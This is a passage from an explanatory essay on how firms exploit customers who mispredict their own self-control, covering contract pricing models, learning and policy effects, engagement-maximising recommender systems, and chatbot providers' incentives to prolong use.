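The honest hotel can win informed guests only when few unaware ones are left to subsidise them. If a share α of guests is unaware, the other hotels charge £80 − α × £20 for a room. Informed guests prefer this to the honest price as long as α × £20 is more than the £5 of effort they spend avoiding the parking charge, so more than a quarter of guests must be unaware. If only a fifth are, the room costs £76 and an informed guest would spend £81 including her effort, so she prefers the honest hotel's £80. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, hotels then stop hiding the parking charge and cut it to £5, and everyone pays £80. While more than a quarter are unaware, each additional guest who learns about the charge wastes another £5 of effort.

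Customers who overlook a parking charge are mistaken about the product, but Gabaix and Laibson note that their results also hold if customers underestimate how much they will use the extra, as people do when they wrongly expect to pay off a credit card every month. The film service with the free month then works like the hotel. Subscribers who cancel on time watch a month of films at the expense of those who mean to cancel and don't. A rival that charged for the first month and ended the subscription automatically would not attract those who cancel on time, because they already have a better deal, or the others, because they expect to cancel on time too.

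This rival will also find it harder to persuade customers than the honest hotel does. A guest can check a parking charge, but the rival's advert has to convince people that they themselves will fail to cancel, and the students in the accounting course believed such things mainly about their classmates. Honesty can even shrink the market, because someone who learns what ink will cost may decide not to buy any printer, including the honest firm's.

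### What competition gives back

The hotel could not separate its informed guests from its naive ones. A firm that offers a choice of contracts often can, as in the example of the plain card and the teaser card, and competition then stops naive customers from subsidizing informed ones. Balzer and Young show that each group pays exactly what it costs to supply the product it ends up using, although naive customers still end up with the wrong product.

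The job with a generous wage that nobody earns shows how much competition helps. With a single employer, the worker ended up with 0.125, when turning the job down would have given her 0.5. Laibson also solves the case in which employers compete for her. They bid the wage for half effort up from 0.25 to 0.5, which is everything she produces, and she ends up with 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. Competition gives her the employer's profit of 0.25, but she still loses 0.125 because she makes only half the effort.

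An honest employer could pay her 1 for an effort of 1 and hold her to it, which would leave her with 0.5. But the others advertise a wage of 1.25 for the same effort, knowing that she won't put it in. She expects their offer to leave her with 0.75 rather than 0.5, so she takes it and ends up with 0.375.

The loss may be smaller when a long-term contract covers spending, according to *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2020). Suppose a fully naive customer with a β of ½ has £90 to spend over three years, earns no interest, and gets satisfaction √c from spending c. Her long-run preference is to spend £30 a year. Competing firms offer her £40 in the first year, nothing in the second and £250 in the third. No firm could afford this if she kept to it, but the contract also lets her switch, in the second year, to £40 then and £10 in the third. By then the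 two options are worth the same to her, because √40 + ½√10 = ½√250, and she switches. The firm pays out £90 and breaks even.

In a longer contract, she expects every year to start saving the next year, but each year she takes an option that postpones the cut in spending again. She can't postpone it in the last year, so she spends the same amount in every other year and a quarter as much in the last. Over three years, she loses about 4 per cent of the satisfaction that an even split would have given her. Over thirty years, with the same yearly income, she loses about 0.4 per cent. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that the loss approaches zero as the contract gets longer, even if customers are free to leave it for another firm.

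A sophisticated customer would commit to spending £60, £15 and £15, because the self who signs the contract is also present-biased. That self would prefer this plan to the naive customer's £40, £40 and £10, but it is worse by the long-run standard. Whether the naive customer was exploited therefore depends on the standard used, and by the long-run standard, fully correcting her belief about her present bias would harm her. Partly correcting it would change nothing, since firms offer the same contract whenever her estimate, β̂, is above her true β.

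This is a striking result, but it doesn't cover many of the cases in which people lose money. Gottlieb and Zhang find several ways for it to fail:

- If the customer can borrow from a second firm in the second year, she can live on the loan and then claim the £250, so no firm will offer her the original contract. Credit cards and many other loans allow this, and the loss then persists however long the contract runs.
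- If firms don't know how present-biased each customer is, a more patient one could sign the same contract and actually collect the £250. To prevent that, firms give all but the most patient customers contracts with too little saving.
- If the contract is about effort instead of spending, a naive person spreads the work as if each further day of delay halved its importance (with β = ½). She behaves less patiently than a sophisticated person, for whom only the first day of delay does this.
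- If there is a single seller, the result becomes efficient over a long enough contract, but the customer ends up worse off than if she had refused it. "Efficient" here means only that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

The theorem also describes what happens in an equilibrium but does not guarantee that one exists. Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Corrigendum* that the original paper missed this, and they supply conditions under which an equilibrium exists.

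### When customers can pay to learn

Even if no firm wants to teach customers, they can still learn from experience or from someone with nothing to sell them. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers incur fewer add-on fees the longer they hold an account. They suggest that customers gradually learn to avoid old hidden charges while firms invent new ones. Consumer magazines can speed up this learning, but the non-profit ones may be short of money and the commercial ones may have reasons to give bad advice. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend actively managing investments, which gives readers a reason to buy the next issue.

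In Balzer and Young's model, as in the credit card example earlier, more customers pay to become sophisticated when the firm takes more from those who stay naive. If the depth of exploitation is x, the share who learn, F(x), is the share whose cost of learning is no more than x. The reach of exploitation is the remaining share, 1 − F(x). A single seller chooses x to maximise

[1 − F(x)][x − L(x)]

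The second bracket is the extra profit from a customer who stays naive. L(x) is the value the firm destroys when it steers her towards a less suitable product to reach that depth.

Suppose the costs of learning are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that F(x) = x, and nothing is wasted, so that L(x) = 0. If beliefs were fixed, the firm would exploit customers as much as possible, setting x = 1. Because customers can learn, it maximises (1 − x)x and chooses x = 0.5. Half the customers learn, at an average cost of 0.25, and the others lose 0.5 each, so the average loss is 0.375. Customers who can learn easily thus protect those who never will, because the firm holds back to avoid prompting more customers to learn. A policy that weakens this restraint can leave customers worse off overall, even if it would help them if their beliefs were fixed.

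Competition can weaken it because competing firms cannot choose the depth. Suppose that, by a visitor's long-run preference, a short visit to a casino town is worth £5 more than it costs to provide, and a long night is worth £75 less. Once inside, she values the long night at £25 more than its cost. The cost of learning to foresee this is again spread evenly between £0 and £100. A single casino must waste more value the deeper it goes, but the waste is proportional to the depth, so it still chooses £50, half the maximum. Half the visitors lose £50 and half pay an average of £25 to learn, so the average loss is £37.50.

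Competing casinos each have to make the most attractive offer they can afford, so they let a visitor either take a £25 welcome bonus and go home or stay for a long night at cost price. A naive visitor expects to take the £25 and go home, but she stays. A casino that planned for her to make only a short visit could afford a bonus of just £5, so it would lose her to the others. She loses £75, while a sophisticated visitor gains £5 from a short visit elsewhere at cost price, so the depth is now £80. Learning is worthwhile for four in five visitors, at an average cost of £40, and the average loss rises to £43.

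The share of naive visitors has fallen from a half to a fifth, but this doesn't show that competition has helped customers. Balzer and Young warn against that inference because, whenever competition harms customers in their model, it also increases the share who learn about themselves. They expect competition to be safer in markets such as fitness, where people do too little, than in gambling or smoking, where they do too much.

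Education can weaken a firm's restraint if it helps only the customers who could already learn at the lowest cost. Suppose a firm has ten naive customers, can take up to £100 from each, and has to treat them alike. Seven could learn to avoid the loss at a cost of £40 each, and three at a cost of £100 each. If the firm takes just under £40 from each, nobody learns and it gets about £400. If it takes just under £100, the seven learn and it gets about £300 from the other three, so it chooses the lower amount. Once education has taught the seven, the firm does better by taking just under £100 from each of the other three.

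Now a course cuts the cost of learning to £25 for the seven customers who already found it easier. To keep those seven naive, the firm could take only £25 from each of the ten, or £250 in total. It earns more by giving up on the seven and taking £100 from each of the other three, or £300. A second course that cut the cost of learning to £70 for those three could reverse this, because the firm would then get only £210 from them.

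| | Cost of learning for the seven | Cost of learning for the three | Depth | Number who learn | Total cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | £40 | £100 | £40 | 0 | £400 |
| Course for the seven | £25 | £100 | £100 | 7 | £475 |
| Courses for both groups | £25 | £70 | £25 | 0 | £250 |

The number of people who learn is a misleading measure of whether a course helps customers. The first course costs customers £75 even though seven people learn, while the second saves them £225 without any increase in learning. Balzer and Young prove that education always helps in their model if it does most for the people who find learning hardest, meaning that it reduces their share among those still naive at every level of cost.

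A cooling-off period gives people a second chance to notice their mistake after they have chosen a contract. Suppose half of those who would otherwise have stayed naive notice it in that time. In the first row of the table, the seven now have less reason to pay £40 to learn, because they may notice the mistake later anyway. The firm can therefore raise the depth to £80 before they would pay to learn. It takes twice as much from half as many people, so customers still lose £400 in total. In an example of Balzer and Young's with a different pattern of waste, strengthening the rule leaves customers worse off until it helps a little over half of them notice. Beyond that point the firm has already reached the maximum depth, so customers start to gain.

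Nudges such as defaults and reminders instead help some people do what they planned. Those people choose the bait outcome, which the firm never expected to supply. The firm then has to make the bait less costly to itself, which makes exploiting the other customers more wasteful. If customers' beliefs are fixed, the firm exploits them less. But its extra profit from each naive customer also falls, so it has less to lose if deeper exploitation leads some of them to learn. In one of Balzer and Young's examples, the depth of exploitation falls gradually as nudges work on more customers, until they work on about 37 per cent. The depth then jumps from about 0.35 to 0.5, and customers as a whole are suddenly worse off.

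All these reversals require naive people to judge correctly what they would gain by becoming sophisticated. This is an odd assumption about people who see nothing wrong with their forecasts. Balzer and Young acknowledge this apparent tension and offer two defences. First, a person may know that she tends to misjudge herself without knowing how, so she can roughly judge an adviser's value before hearing the advice. Second, the model may be a simplified version of a slower process in which people who lose more are more likely to find out why.

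The first defence fits poorly with Fedyk's participants, who saw present bias in other people and none in themselves. Suppose people notice only a fraction φ of the loss x from their naivety, and learn if the cost of learning is less than φx. With learning costs spread evenly and no waste, the firm maximises (1 − φx)x, so its best depth x is 1/(2φ), up to the maximum of 1. If people notice half their loss, the firm chooses a depth of 1, just as it would if nobody could learn. Half of them still learn, but the average loss is 0.625, compared with 0.375 when people notice their full loss.

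If people notice none of their loss, their beliefs are in effect fixed, and Balzer and Young's results for fixed beliefs apply, in which competition, education and nudges all help customers. Doubting that naive people protect themselves is therefore also a reason to doubt the warnings about policy, since both assume that people notice some of their loss. The second defence is more convincing for large, repeated losses, such as those from payday loans, than for a small monthly subscription that nobody checks. All of this is theory, and the examples show what can happen but not how often.

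### Asking people who have already been

Colleges give surprise quizzes, take attendance and ban laptops, and employers set deadlines and ask for progress reports. These rules push people to do work they might otherwise put off, yet colleges advertise climbing walls and juice bars instead. Laibson calls this the commitment puzzle. Institutions would advertise discipline if students and workers knew they needed it, and if they didn't know, we would expect institutions to exploit them, as the employer with the generous wage did.

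Laibson argues that people often don't try to forecast their own behaviour. A job's travel policies, review procedures and promotion rules make it too complicated for that, so job seekers ask employees whether they like working there, or read the ratings. Laibson calls this model-free forecasting, a term from neuroscience, because it relies on past results instead of a model of how one will respond to incentives.

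The same worker can now choose between two employers. The lax one lets her make an effort of 0.5 for a wage of 0.5, and the strict one pays 1 for an effort of 1 and penalises anything less. Former workers count both effort and pay in full, because neither is immediate any longer. They rate the lax job at 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 and the strict one at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The worker joins the strict employer without knowing why its staff are happier. In Laibson's model-free equilibrium, competition leads all employers to supply this discipline. They don't advertise it, because a naive applicant would see only a restriction.

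Competition helps here even though the worker still misjudges how hard she would work, because she no longer uses that judgement to choose an employer. Laibson cites a similar argument by the economic historian Gregory Clark, who proposed that workers in the Industrial Revolution in effect hired capitalists to make them work. Laibson presents his own account as a conjecture that needs testing.

The arrangement also works only if people can't leave immediately. On the day, when the worker gives the wage half weight, the strict job is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to her and the lax one 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, so she would switch to the lax job that morning if she could. Changing jobs usually takes longer, but anyone can stop an exercise video immediately. Laibson adds that nobody, except perhaps a spouse, enforces discipline over housework or meals at home.

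The mechanism can fail when data are poor. Unhappy employees rarely speak at careers fairs, and some firms have been accused of pressing or paying staff to write good reviews. Useful figures may not exist at all, because their benefits are shared and nobody has much reason to collect them. Many gyms record every visit with a swipe card but generally don't publish how often the average member comes. Laibson suggests that regulators could require them to.

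The New England gym members could have learned from a published average how seldom people like them went, but it would have helped only those who thought it applied to them. People are sometimes right to ignore an average. Laibson gives the example of a beginner who concludes that dangerous rapids are safe because most kayakers who run them come back unhurt.

Ratings may also fail to reflect delayed harm. A coal miner may rate a job highly years before it damages his lungs, and a worker can't tell from experience whether her pension is adequate until she retires. Laibson thinks such long-term consequences may justify government action, for example compulsory retirement saving.

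The timing of ratings also matters. Laibson's result depends on people rating from memory, when they weigh the effort and the reward equally. If a website asked the two employers' workers for a rating during their shift, when the effort was immediate and the wage was still to come, they would rate the strict job at 0 and the lax one at 0.125. The lax employer would have the better reputation, and new workers who relied on the ratings would end up with 0.375 instead of 0.5. A casino would similarly gain from asking visitors for ratings at the table, when they give the pleasure full weight and the later harm only half.

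## Whether a recommender that maximises engagement has the same incentive

Recommender systems choose which posts or videos a person sees next, using records of what people click, how long they watch and whether they reply. Like the casino that asks for ratings at the table, these systems therefore learn about people mostly while they are being tempted.

A recommender doesn't write contracts, so the earlier pricing models don't apply to it directly. The argument that it has the same incentive as the gym or the lender needs four premises:

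1. What people choose in the moment departs from their long-run preference.
2. The system earns its reward from those momentary choices.
3. It can find content that widens the gap between the two.
4. Users neither leave nor retrain it.

Wrong forecasts matter mainly to the fourth premise, because a person who foresees wasting an evening can stay away from the recommender or try to change what it shows them.

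### Learning from the moment of temptation

The gym and laboratory evidence supports the first premise, and Allcott and colleagues attribute some social media use to self-control problems. Much of what people watch may be what they would have chosen in advance, but the argument only requires that some of it isn't.

The second premise is mostly true of the large platforms. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists what the company's software predicts, including how long someone will spend watching videos after opening one. The software also predicts whether the person would press "Interested" if asked, and uses a language model to assess how informative a post is. The target is therefore largely, but not entirely, momentary behaviour.

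A feed lacks several features that accounted for most of the exploitation in the contracts. Advertisers usually pay for the feed, so the platform can't charge users a higher fee when they are optimistic about their future behaviour. It earns only from what users actually do. Users sign nothing and can leave at any time, so they don't face the kind of penalty that turned the borrower's small misjudgement into a large loss. The platform also doesn't have to design a bait outcome, because users supply their own when they plan to watch a few videos and go to bed.

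A recommender can also adjust what it offers each user after every swipe, whereas a gym sets its prices in advance. A gym member who has learned what her contract costs her can use that knowledge when she considers the next one, but a user who has learned how last year's feed affected her evenings may know little about the effect of this month's.

### A host who refills the bowl

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that users can lose out even if the platform wants only to please them. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

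In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person looks at one item after another, and two systems in the person's mind control when to stop. After each item, the reflective system still wants more with probability q. Once it no longer wants more, further items are worth nothing to it. With probability p, which they call the content's moreishness, the item appeals to the impulsive system, and the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. They judge the person's welfare by the reflective system's preferences, much as under the long-run criterion.

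Let v be the average value of an item while the person still wants more, and W the value of spending the same time elsewhere. Then, for anyone who visits,

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. Each item has a one in five chance of being the last one the person wants, so a visit contains five useful items on average, each worth 1 more than the alternative. The person then stays until an item fails to tempt them, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes 1.

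At p = 0.5, a visit lasts 6 items and is worth 4. At p = 0.8, it lasts 9 items and is worth 1, and at p = 0.9 it would last 14 items and be worth −4. The reflective system in this model is sophisticated, so it correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. It decides whether to start a visit but can't stop the impulsive system during one. The person therefore stays away when p exceeds 5/6, the point at which five wasted items cancel the gain from five useful ones.

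A platform that takes longer visits as a sign of happier users would conclude that its users were getting happier as p rose from 0 to 5/6, because visits would grow from 5 items to 10. Then the person would suddenly quit. Just before that, when engagement is highest, a visit is worth nothing to them. A monopolist also leaves a sophisticated customer with nothing, but does it to make money, whereas this platform may have been trying to maximise the user's welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an altruistic outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder the feed would face the same problem if the plug-in could observe only behaviour.

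More engagement can also be a good sign. If the platform finds better content, so that v and q both rise, visits become longer and more valuable. The length of visits alone isn't enough to tell which change has taken place.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. An example they give of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Suppose p is 0 and the series raises q from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers v from 2 to 1.4. Visits double from 5 items to 10, and their value falls from 5 to 4. The viewer is worse off because the series is a slower way to learn, not because they gave in to temptation or made a wrong forecast.

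Some moreishness can be good for users if it comes with better content. Suppose instead that v = 2 + 0.8p, with q back at 0.8. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens a visit from 5 items to 6 and raises its value from 5 to 6. Any further increase makes visits longer but less valuable, and when p reaches about 0.9, a visit lasts nearly 14 items and has no value. Engagement is a nearly ideal target if no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. A platform that can choose among millions of videos has little reason to expect either condition to hold.

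The layout of the page also affects moreishness. Automatic play raises p because it gives the reflective system fewer chances to step in. In a version of the model in which people choose from several thumbnails, each extra thumbnail is another chance to tempt them. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of doing so, a page with five tempts the user 67 per cent of the time.

### The user who expects to stop

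Kleinberg and colleagues don't include a naive user, but one is easy to add to their model. Suppose she believes p is 0, so she expects to watch the five items she wants and then leave. She expects a visit to be worth 5 whatever the true p is, so she keeps coming.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | True value of a visit | Value the naive user expects | Does a sophisticated user visit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
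| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 | 5 | No |

The participation constraint therefore protects only people who foresee the problem. At p = 0.9, the sophisticated user doesn't visit and gets 0, while the naive user loses 4 on every visit. The naive user would stop visiting if she knew this, so her case meets the definition of exploitation given earlier.

At p = 0.8, however, her wrong forecast makes no difference. She wastes four items per visit, but so does the sophisticated user, who comes anyway because a visit is still worth 1. The platform gains from their lack of self-control, and would gain just as much if everyone forecast correctly. Much of the time that people regret spending online may also be due to a lack of self-control rather than a wrong forecast.

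Sophisticated users can protect naive ones if everyone gets the same feed. Suppose half the users are sophisticated and half are fully naive. At a p of 5/6, everyone visits and watches 10 items. With a higher p, the platform loses the sophisticated half, so it gains only if the others watch more than 20 items each, which requires a p above 15/16. If no content is that moreish, the platform does best by keeping p at 5/6. This protection disappears when a personalised feed sets a different p for each user. The platform can then raise p for each person until that person's visits fall off, without knowing who is naive.

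The lack of a price also matters. If the platform charged for each visit and earned nothing from viewing time, a sophisticated user would pay up to 5 when p is 0 but only 1 when p is 0.8, so the platform would want p to be as low as possible. A naive user would pay 5 in either case, so the platform would gain nothing by raising p. When advertisers pay for viewing time, nobody pays the platform to keep p low. The result is also wasteful, unlike the gym contract. At p = 0.9, the user loses 9 on wasted items, and the platform gains whatever advertisers will pay for nine more views.

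A naive user may eventually learn what a visit is worth to her. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people don't have to know p, only the overall value of a visit, and they could judge that from past visits, as Laibson's job seekers judge employers from former workers' ratings. But if p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, a user who relies on her memory of earlier visits will expect to gain 1 and will instead lose 4.

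### What people watch and what they say they value

Field studies can help show whether real recommenders favour content that people would rather not have seen. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their co-authors surveyed 715 users of X, formerly Twitter, about 19 basic values such as humility and hedonism, then scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with, which the system treats as a sign of interest.

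Milli, Carroll and colleagues found something similar on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first, the engagement ranking favoured emotionally charged posts hostile to an opposing group, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news posts by their stated preferences, and the resulting feeds had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants saw about as much from across the political spectrum as the engagement-maximising feed would have shown them, and did not fill their feeds with posts from their own political side. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that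 reordering posts from people's own X timelines by values they held produced feeds substantially different from X's, even though the pool of posts was the same.

These gaps are good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to stated values, but they don't show that people regret what they watched. Someone who values tolerance may have good reason to read an intolerant post and reply to it. The gaps also don't show that users mispredict their own behaviour, because stating a value is different from predicting what you will do.

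Experiments that change people's feeds come closer to measuring what the extra engagement is worth. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on wellbeing. We would expect this result if the extra use was worth about as much as whatever it replaced, or if the benefit or harm was too small to detect.

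William Brady and his co-authors randomly assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build ranking systems, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election: one maximised predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one reduced the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts. According to Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), users with the third feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than users with the engagement feed. The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by nearly 80 per cent relative to the newest-first feed, but it did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

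In the largest experiment, by contrast, people reported slightly worse experiences when their feeds were ranked to reduce political hostility, for example by promoting posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rankings, using a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. The average effect was 0.038 standard deviations, and most of it came from two rankings, one that inserted news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. A ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones had no significant effect on reported experience.

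Stray and colleagues chose their rankings to benefit society rather than to match what each user wanted, so their result doesn't show that engagement is a good measure of what users want. It is still a reason not to assume that a feed will suit people better if it departs from ranking by engagement.

A more direct test of moreishness would be to ask people how long they wanted to stay. In the worked example, a user at p = 0.9 would say five items but watch fourteen. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people after a visit how worthwhile it was. They show that beyond some point, longer visits are worth less if p is greater than q, meaning that temptation tends to outlast interest, and worth more if q is greater than p. A platform could learn which case applies from a fairly small survey, then decide how far to trust its much larger records of behaviour.

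### Training the feed

Users can also try to change what a recommender shows them by skipping what they don't want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worth the effort. In its model, the user's reflective system determines whether they engage with an item, and their impulsive system determines for how long. The recommender has to infer what sort of user it has from which items they accept.

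One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose each calm piece is worth 10 to her and each of the singer's songs is worth 8, but the singer keeps her listening for twice as long. If enough other users want the singer, the system will play the singer by default. She can correct it by refusing a song, which costs her 8 now and gains her 2 on every later occasion. She must look more than five occasions ahead for this to pay, counting the present one. In general, her horizon has to be longer than

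r(b)/[r(b) − r(a)]

where r(b) is the value of the item she wants and r(a) the value of the tempting one. If the singer's songs were worth 9 to her, the threshold would be ten occasions. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the tempting item every time, and the system never learns that she wanted something else.

The horizon is longest when the two items are almost equally good, which is also when the user loses least by giving up. But these small losses add up if the system makes the same choice hundreds of times.

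Shirali finds that a signal that is slightly inconvenient to send makes it easier for a user to train the system. Suppose she can press a "not interested" button, and the nuisance of doing so takes 1 off her payoff. The button lets her tell the system what she wants without refusing every song by the singer. She can accept just under half of them, which is worth about 4, and press the button. The occasion on which she trains the system is then worth 3 instead of 0, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 occasions to 3.5.

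In Shirali's model, users know what each item is worth to them and discount the future at a steady rate. Present bias, which Shirali leaves out, would make training harder. Suppose the same listener has a β of 0.75 and otherwise doesn't discount the future. Compared with starting next time, starting now costs her 8 immediately and gains her 10 on the next occasion, which counts as only 7.5, so she decides to start next time. If she is naive, she believes she will, but she puts it off again every time, as the film subscriber did with cancelling. With the button, starting now costs her 5 and gains her 7 next time, which counts as 5.25, so she presses it. A small reduction in the immediate cost can help even someone who doesn't foresee her own delay.

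Buttons and settings help only if they capture what people want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), one group of participants compared a baseline feed with a feed based on an interview, and 48 per cent preferred the interview-based feed while 29 per cent preferred the baseline. Another group chose settings by hand, and 33 per cent preferred the resulting feed while 28 per cent preferred the baseline. People may therefore get little from the controls even when they use them.

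Many users don't switch away from the default feed. X let its users switch to a chronological feed in 2023, but when the study by Gauthier and colleagues began, 76 per cent of participants were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Some of them probably preferred it. Switching it off also doesn't undo all its effects, because users who had started following political activists while on the algorithmic feed kept following them afterwards.

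### Whether losing users keeps a platform honest

A platform that wastes people's evenings may eventually lose them, so an engineer could argue that retention, meaning whether people keep coming back over months, is a safer target than the length of each visit. Kleinberg and colleagues give this some support by suggesting that platforms look at how many people visit as well as how long they stay, because a change that lengthens visits but drives people away is probably making the content more moreish.

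Suppose half the users in the worked example have something better to do with their time, so that W is 1.5 for them and 1 for the rest. Those with the higher W stay away once p exceeds 0.625. A platform that maximises only the length of visits will raise p to 5/6, which gives visits of 10 items but loses these users. One that maximises total viewing will stop at 0.625, because everyone still comes and watches 6.7 items, compared with an average of 5 per potential user at 5/6. A visit is then worth 3.3 to the users with a W of 1, instead of nothing at 5/6.

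But this works because sophisticated users skip visits that aren't worth making. If everyone believes that p is 0, both groups keep coming however high p is, and total viewing keeps rising as p rises. Attendance starts to fall only when people learn that they were wrong, and even then habit may bring them back. Return visits are also engagement, so a platform that aims for retention still judges users' welfare by their behaviour, but over a longer period.

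In the X experiment, the algorithmic feed did not drive people away. Of the users Gauthier and colleagues moved to it, 82 per cent were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The experiment's seven weeks may be too short to show the lasting effect, since industry experience cited by Stray and colleagues suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking.

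In the longer experiment, Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings had only small effects on use. On average, the rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's own ranking evidently wasn't maximising these users' time, at least on desktop computers, the only devices the experiment covered. A platform in that position could change its feed without losing viewing time.

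*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop of 18 specialists from industry and academia, concludes that signals other than engagement can improve results for both platforms and society. Meta reports in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that a model trained on survey answers raised engagement, retention and satisfaction. The survey asked "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). The answers can identify a dull or irritating video, but someone could give fourteen videos full marks and still wish they had stopped after five.

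A platform may also have its own reasons to avoid tiring people out. In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) fitted an addiction model to short-video viewing records, including about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers. In their model, watching at first makes the next video more appealing, and then fatigue sets in. The turning point for the volunteers came after 6.7 minutes on average. They then trained a language model, AddictSim, to predict how long people would watch, and tested it on feeds reordered to include more varied videos. In its predictions, the turning point moved to about 2.3 minutes, and earlier viewing no longer made the next video more appealing.

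Xu and colleagues got that result from simulated users, and they used the same addiction model to train the simulator and score the feeds. They define utility as the estimated chance of a click plus the share of the video watched, which measures engagement rather than anything users said they valued. They recommend variety to protect teenagers, but add that platforms could use the same findings to grow. A platform that knew when each adult user was about to tire could schedule its videos to stop just before then, and so keep the user coming back for longer.

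## Chatbots and personal assistants that benefit from longer use

Whether a chatbot's provider gains from longer use depends on who pays it and for what. The provider has to run a large model to produce every reply, so a customer who talks for an extra hour can cost it money, whereas a video platform spends very little to show someone one more short video.

### Four ways to charge for an assistant

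Suppose each message costs the provider 2p in computing, and a customer plans to send 500 messages a month. The table shows the provider's monthly profit under three kinds of payment, depending on how many messages she actually sends.

| | 200 messages | 500 messages, as planned | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of £20 | £16 | £10 | £0 |
| Advertising worth 3p a message | £2 | £5 | £10 |
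| Fee of 5p a message | £6 | £15 | £30 |

Like the gym, a provider that charges a flat fee earns most from a customer who overestimates her use. If she pays £20 but sends only 200 messages, which would have cost £10 at 5p each, she has wasted £10. A provider that relies on advertising or charges per message earns most from a customer who underestimates her use.

A naive person who subscribes to a chatbot to practise Spanish will probably overestimate how much she will use it, because the effort comes before the benefit. If she subscribes for company in the evenings, she will probably underestimate her use, because the pleasure is immediate. The provider can therefore profit from a £20 plan when she practises Spanish less than she expected, and lose money on the same plan when she chats more than she expected.

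The fourth method is a commission on purchases. Suppose a £100 jacket gives its buyer £60 worth of pleasure straight away but means going without £100 worth of other things later. If she chose in advance, she would refuse it. On the day, with a β of ½, the later sacrifice feels like £50, so she buys it. She loses £40 by her long-run preference, and the assistant's provider earns £3 if it takes a 3 per cent commission. A sophisticated customer might withhold her card details from an assistant that shows her jackets, but a naive one sees no need to because she expects to buy only what she needs.

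### How the main assistants make their money

OpenAI combines several of these methods. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, business contracts and usage-based charges to developers. ChatGPT shows advertisements on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, but not on the more expensive plans. By October 2026, the advertisements ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*.

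In August, ChatGPT's advertisements were earning OpenAI money at a rate of $1 billion a year, and more than a billion people used ChatGPT every week, which works out to less than a dollar a year per user. Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps. OpenAI's advertising reason to prolong use is therefore still much weaker than Meta's, even allowing for the difference between American users and users worldwide.

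A provider's reason to prolong conversations also depends on what advertisers pay for. OpenAI bills them by views or by clicks. Payment by view rewards a provider for giving more answers with an advertisement underneath, while payment by click rewards conversations that lead towards a purchase. When OpenAI set out its plans in January, it said it would not place advertisements near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Under that rule, the company may earn advertising revenue from a five-minute conversation about sofas, but it earns none from an hour-long conversation about depression, which still costs it money to run.

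OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also promises, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A company can keep that promise and still earn more when people stay longer. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to keep people chatting longer and returning more often, although the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic, which relies on business contracts and subscriptions, has a commercial interest in making this argument because its ad-free assistant, Claude, competes with ChatGPT.

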